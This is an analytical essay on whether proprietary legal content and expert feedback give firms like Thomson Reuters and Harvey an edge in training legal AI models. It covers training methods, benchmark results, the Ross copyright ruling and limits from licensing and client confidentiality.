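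Usage records are hard to interpret. Suppose a model drafts a confidentiality clause that lasts five years, and the lawyer changes it to two. The lawyer may have worried that a court would refuse to enforce the longer term, the client may have disliked it, or the other side may have insisted on the change. The record is the same in all three cases. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous, since the lawyer may have checked it carefully or been in a hurry. Experts' edits can be mistaken, too. Many of the changes that demand planners make to forecasts are wrong, but those errors show up later in sales figures, while legal edits rarely get such a check.

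A large number of records can partly make up for this. If a drafting tool produces a million drafts a year, lawyers edit 200,000 of them, and 5% of those edits fix a legal error, the firm gets 10,000 corrections without paying a lawyer for any of them. It then has to find them among 190,000 edits made for other reasons. A judge model could pick out the edits that change a clause's legal effect, and lawyers could check a sample.

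### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, tested the value of its holdings in August 2026. Chen and colleagues retrained two open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the larger became Thomson-1.0-Large.

The technical team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists, and finished three months after its first experiments with the larger Qwen model. The final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project, so it is a poor guide to what another firm would have to spend. The total includes staff, computing, experts' pay and outside partners, and most of it went on research and engineering that the company can reuse.

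Training began with the model's values. Experts questioned an early model on a range of subjects, including disputed political and historical ones, then edited or rewrote replies that broke a published set of principles. Each original reply and its revised version formed a preference pair.

Next, the researchers trained the model on 200 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which the company and a partner had selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third came from documents such as court rulings, contracts, news and practical guidance. Another third consisted of versions of those documents rewritten by a language model, and the rest was general material to limit forgetting. The training still weakened some of the model's general skills, so the researchers blended its parameters with those of the earlier version. They then used preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

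### Turning documents into preferences

Chen and colleagues produced legal preference pairs without asking lawyers to compare answers. A language model took a passage written by an expert and made up a question that the passage answers. Several models then tried to answer it without seeing the passage. In one version, a critic that could see the passage gave the model in training one hint at a time, such as a missing point or a mistake to fix. A judge model that could also see the passage then chose a better and a worse answer. The researchers write that "no practitioner is in the loop at generation time", but each pair still depends on a passage that a practitioner wrote.

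They also built preference pairs from the structure of court rulings. One ruling concerned prosecutors who had allegedly directed a police investigation and claimed immunity from lawsuits. The preferred answer listed the three legal rules that the court had applied to those facts. The rejected answer listed rules from the same ruling about whether the county and the prosecutors' office could be sued. Those rules were real and closely related, so the model had to learn which rules matter to a question. Any developer could do the same with public rulings, but only the publisher and its licensees can use its practice guides this way.

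### What the lawyers added

Lawyers and other experts wrote training questions like the ones they ask in their daily work. They kept to their own areas, avoided using language models, and asked only questions for which they had a clear idea of the right answer. Experts also refined the questions' rubrics, each of which had four to six criteria scored from 1 to 7.

The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Suppose an answer gets 7 on four criteria and 1 on commercial sense. Its ordinary average is 5.8, but its geometric mean is lower:

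(7 × 7 × 7 × 7 × 1)^(1/5) = 4.7

This makes it harder for fluency to mask a serious weakness, as it often does under rubrics that simply add up points. A reply to a drafting request also scored zero if it wasn't the kind of document the lawyer had asked for.

These rubrics graded the quality of the reasoning, because a judge model without access to legal sources can't reliably tell whether an answer is correct. Other rewards covered correctness. A program checked whether each case the model cited existed in a database, and a judge model checked whether the cited source supported the claim. These checks relied on the company's content and involved no lawyer at the time of scoring. During one stage of the smaller model's training, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from about 47% to 65%, and the share with no citation fell from about 13% to 1%.

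Experts also prepared more than 11,000 items for the company's 20 internal tests. Chen and colleagues thank 29 core experts by name, and report that these experts proposed new training tasks and pointed out flaws in plans for collecting data. A contractor who knows the developer only as "the client" would find it hard to give this kind of advice.

### Did the training produce a better legal model?

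Thomson-1.0-Large did much better than its base model on the company's legal tests, but no better than the best general models:

| Model | Average of ten legal categories | Legal research | Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 78.4 | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (its base) | 73.3 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 86.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 78.1 | 89.0 | 84.6 |
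| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 76.1 |

Training improved the base model in all ten legal categories. The largest gain, 15 points on a test of longer legal assignments from the legal AI company Harvey, accounts for almost 30% of the improvement in the average. Thomson's leads of 0.1 points over Claude and 0.3 over GLM are too small to mean anything. In tax, another of its developer's specialties, Thomson averaged 85.1, behind Kimi K3 at 86.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.3.

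Thomson Reuters could have downloaded GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and almost matched its own model's average legal score without training anything. Chen and colleagues put their base model roughly level with the leading models of November 2025, so about seven months of general progress raised legal performance about as much as their whole training process did. However, GLM's developer may also have bought legal feedback, so this doesn't show that such feedback is unnecessary. Retraining GLM might also have produced a better model than either GLM or the one Thomson Reuters trained.

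The legal research column is the most useful for separating the effect of the company's content from that of its training, because every model could search the same licensed legal databases. Claude did best, and the untrained Qwen model was only 1.6 points behind Thomson. With just 53 questions, the order could easily change, but there is no sign that training on the company's material gave Thomson a lead when its rivals could search the same databases.

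Compared with the original Qwen, completeness on this test rose from 0.82 to 0.87, and factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources support, fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Chen and colleagues emphasise larger gains, from 0.71 to 0.87 in completeness and from 0.71 to 0.83 in factuality. They measure these from Snowdon, the version of the model that came out of the values stage, which did worse than Qwen.

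### How much came from the experts?

None of the main comparisons removes only the experts' questions, edits and rubrics, so their contribution is uncertain. The best clue comes from tests made up of lawyers' everyday questions, which closely resemble the questions lawyers wrote for training. The smaller Thomson model scored 90.2 on these tests, up from 82.6 for its base model, and the larger one scored 89.2, up from 86.7. This kind of feedback seems to have added less to the larger model, which had the better base, as the transfer view predicts. Both gains would probably be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

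The evidence about the documents is slightly better. When the researchers gave two versions of the model the same later training, the one first trained on the selected documents did better on both legal and general tests, provided that the document training was intensive and the blending cautious. The document training also included general material, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the company's own documents.

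A firm with no expert data could also have got much of the improvement by using more computing on each answer. When the original Qwen model wrote three answers to each question and merged them into one, its average over four groups of tests rose from about 65 to 71.2. Thomson averaged 71.9 with a single answer. Merging takes about four times as much computing per question, so training is still the better choice for a firm with many users.

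Thomson got worse on one professional standard, which the company calls robustness and measures with two tests. One checks whether the model notices that a legal question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction. In the other, a user tells the model to draft an argument based on a precedent that a court has since overruled, and the model should not comply. Thomson's combined score was 60.3, compared with 66.7 for Qwen, even though Thomson was better at noticing missing facts (57.9 against 52.7). If the combined score is a simple average, Thomson scored about 63 on the overruled precedents, Qwen about 81 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 99.

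By the same calculation, Snowdon scored only about 33, so the damage probably happened in the values stage, and later training repaired part of it. The values stage did achieve its main aim, raising the score for political neutrality from 51.5 to 85.3, and the score reached 97.3 by the end of training. A firm's own feedback can evidently change a model a great deal where the firm wants a different standard from the original developer's. But the final model was easier to persuade to use a case that is no longer good law, even though the company's business includes telling lawyers which cases still are.

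### A blind test with unequal libraries

Chen and colleagues also ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors, probably the company's own staff, set 3,035 tasks and chose between two answers. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons with each of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other model's in 26% to 33%.

However, Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search only the web. The editors rated the answers about equally for legal soundness, with differences of no more than 2.4 points out of 100. Thomson scored 5 to 10 points higher on completeness and also led on usefulness. The researchers hid the models' names, but citations to the company's databases may still have shown the editors which answers were Thomson's.

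In another comparison, the editors preferred the full Thomson system to a version without the legal tools on 57% of legal questions, and preferred the reduced version on 24%. The full system also had detailed instructions, which may have helped. Still, access to the databases probably explains much of Thomson's lead over its rivals. On general questions, the full system did slightly worse, winning 32% of comparisons and losing 39%.

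The publisher's content is clearly valuable, but mostly as reference material for a model to search. The publisher can offer the same databases through any good model, including one it didn't train.

### Harvey's custom model

Harvey tried to get a similar advantage without owning a legal publisher. LawNext (2024) reported in May that Harvey had worked with OpenAI on a custom-trained model for case law and planned to sell access to its case-law models. According to OpenAI, the two companies started with Delaware rulings and then added the rest of US case law, equivalent to 10 billion tokens. Lawyers at ten of the largest law firms compared the custom model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred them 97% of the time.

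That is a far larger margin than Thomson's, but the comparison was with GPT-4, which was much weaker than the models of 2026. Lawyers also tend to prefer longer answers, as they did in *JudgmentBench*, so some of the preference may have had little to do with legal accuracy.

The advantage didn't last. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, a market research note, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all beat the custom model on Harvey's own test, BigLaw Bench, and that Harvey then dropped it. This is a second-hand account, though the models it names all came out within about a year of the custom one. Harvey began sending each task to whichever outside model suited it, and concentrated on connecting those models to law firms' documents and routines.

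After Harvey no longer needed a model of its own, feedback from its specialized field still helped it choose a general one. A case study by the software company ZenML describes how Harvey tested GPT-4.1 before adopting it. Harvey used BigLaw Bench for a rough first measure, then had human raters evaluate the answers.

Harvey has since gone back to training, this time with open-weight models and for different reasons. It reports better performance on agentic tasks and lower costs, while the model's knowledge of textbook law stayed strong. Thomson's largest gain was also on longer assignments. In both cases, general models had caught up on legal knowledge, and training was more useful for teaching a model to complete long legal assignments.

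OpenAI's product for clinicians is a partly similar case in medicine. GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional inside that product than by itself. Because the model was the same, the gain came from what OpenAI had built around it, much as Thomson's lead in the blind test came largely from its databases. But OpenAI is a general AI developer, not a publisher or a vendor of health records.

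### Copyright after the Ross ruling

Copyright gives publishers some control over who can train on their content. The leading American case is *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw. The appeals judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains how Ross obtained its training data.

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a ruling, and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from rulings, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote, so their links in effect served as expert judgments that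 a passage answered a question.

On 29 September 2026, the court of appeals held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, which under American law allows some copying without permission. It counted heavily against Ross that it used the material for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had also used its headnotes to train its own AI search feature. The decision covers 2,243 headnotes that the trial judge found Ross had copied in its questions, and parts of the case remain undecided.

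Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether training AI can be fair use. The ruling's reach is less clear. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the Ross case differs from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's system only found existing passages and didn't write new text, the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner.

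Campaigners disagree about the result. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the reasoning also threatens developers of generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That objection has some force, because Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes short and generally follow a court's language. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes at issue, because the trial judge chose only those where Ross's question closely matched the headnote and clearly differed from the ruling it summarized.

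Even under a broad reading of the decision, a rival can have its own lawyers read the rulings and write the questions, because Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the rulings. If a lawyer took half an hour to write the question and find the passages for each memo, 25,000 memos would cost about $1.9 million at $150 an hour. That is a serious expense for a start-up but a small one for a large AI developer. Copyright therefore protects a publisher better against small competitors than against the companies most able to build a rival product.

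### Confidential records

A firm that stores usage records may not be free to train on them. Because lawyers have a duty to keep their clients' affairs confidential, law firms commonly forbid software suppliers to train on their documents. Hospitals have similar duties to patients, so a vendor of health-record software can't simply treat doctors' edits as its own training data.

General developers face the same problem. According to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, but the company doesn't use conversations in its dedicated Health section to train its foundation models. Users can connect their medical records in that section, so it should contain some of the most informative cases.

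Anonymising records can help, but it may also remove the details that made the expert's judgment correct. An expert's change to a dose makes sense only if the record still includes the patient's age, weight and other medicines, and a rare combination of those details may identify the patient. A heavily anonymised record could therefore lead experts to disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did when information was missing, and could teach a model to change doses for no visible reason.

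### Licences and contractors

Owners of content can also license it. In 2025 LexisNexis, Westlaw's main American competitor, agreed to make its case law and citation service available inside Harvey's product. This kind of licence lets a model look up material when it answers a question, which is a different permission from training on it. Judging by Thomson's results, looking up material may be more valuable than training on it.

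An owner can refuse to license its data to a direct competitor, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross before Ross turned to LegalEase. Developers of the leading closed models also impose restrictions, and their terms generally forbid customers to use the models' answers to train competing ones. Chen and colleagues say that all their training data and use of AI models were permissively licensed, and they used open-weight models for much of the writing and judging of answers. A firm without the staff to run such models would have fewer options.

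Contractors can carry material out of a closed firm. A banker who leaves a job may use skills learned there, but the spreadsheets belong to the bank, and a developer that trains on them could face a lawsuit even if it never asked for them. In the Ross case, for example, LegalEase and its subcontractor did the copying, but Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible. Mercor avoids much of this risk in projects where professionals invent a company and write its documents, although invented files probably leave out some of the mess of real ones.

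### What a general developer can't hire

General developers already hire from the same professions as established firms, either directly or through companies such as Mercor. A developer with enough money can therefore reproduce most of what those firms' expert staff provide, although building a team that stays together and helps plan the training may take longer.

Usage records are harder to reproduce, because a general developer's largest collection comes from the public. Patients who thank ChatGPT for an answer about warfarin aren't giving expert feedback, even if there are millions of them. The edits doctors and lawyers make to a model's drafts are more informative. The companies that sold these professionals their specialized software used to receive most of those edits, but that advantage shrinks as professionals move to products such as OpenAI's for clinicians. Chen and colleagues expect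 OpenAI and Anthropic to have better records than anyone else of how people ask general questions.

The scarcity view is strongest where a firm's records contain measurements. A developer can hire a medicinal chemist, but the chemist can't recall the results of thousands of failed experiments that a former employer never published, and repeating them would take years. It can also hire a delivery driver, but recreating a record like Amazon's 9,184 routes would require running a real delivery operation. In law and medicine, more of the records consist of professional opinion, which other members of the profession can supply.

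In law, publishers' databases are still an important exception. They have to stay up to date as courts overrule cases and legislatures change statutes, so a rival would have to match years of past work and then keep paying editors. Thomson Reuters can keep this advantage without training a model, as long as it controls which models can search its databases.
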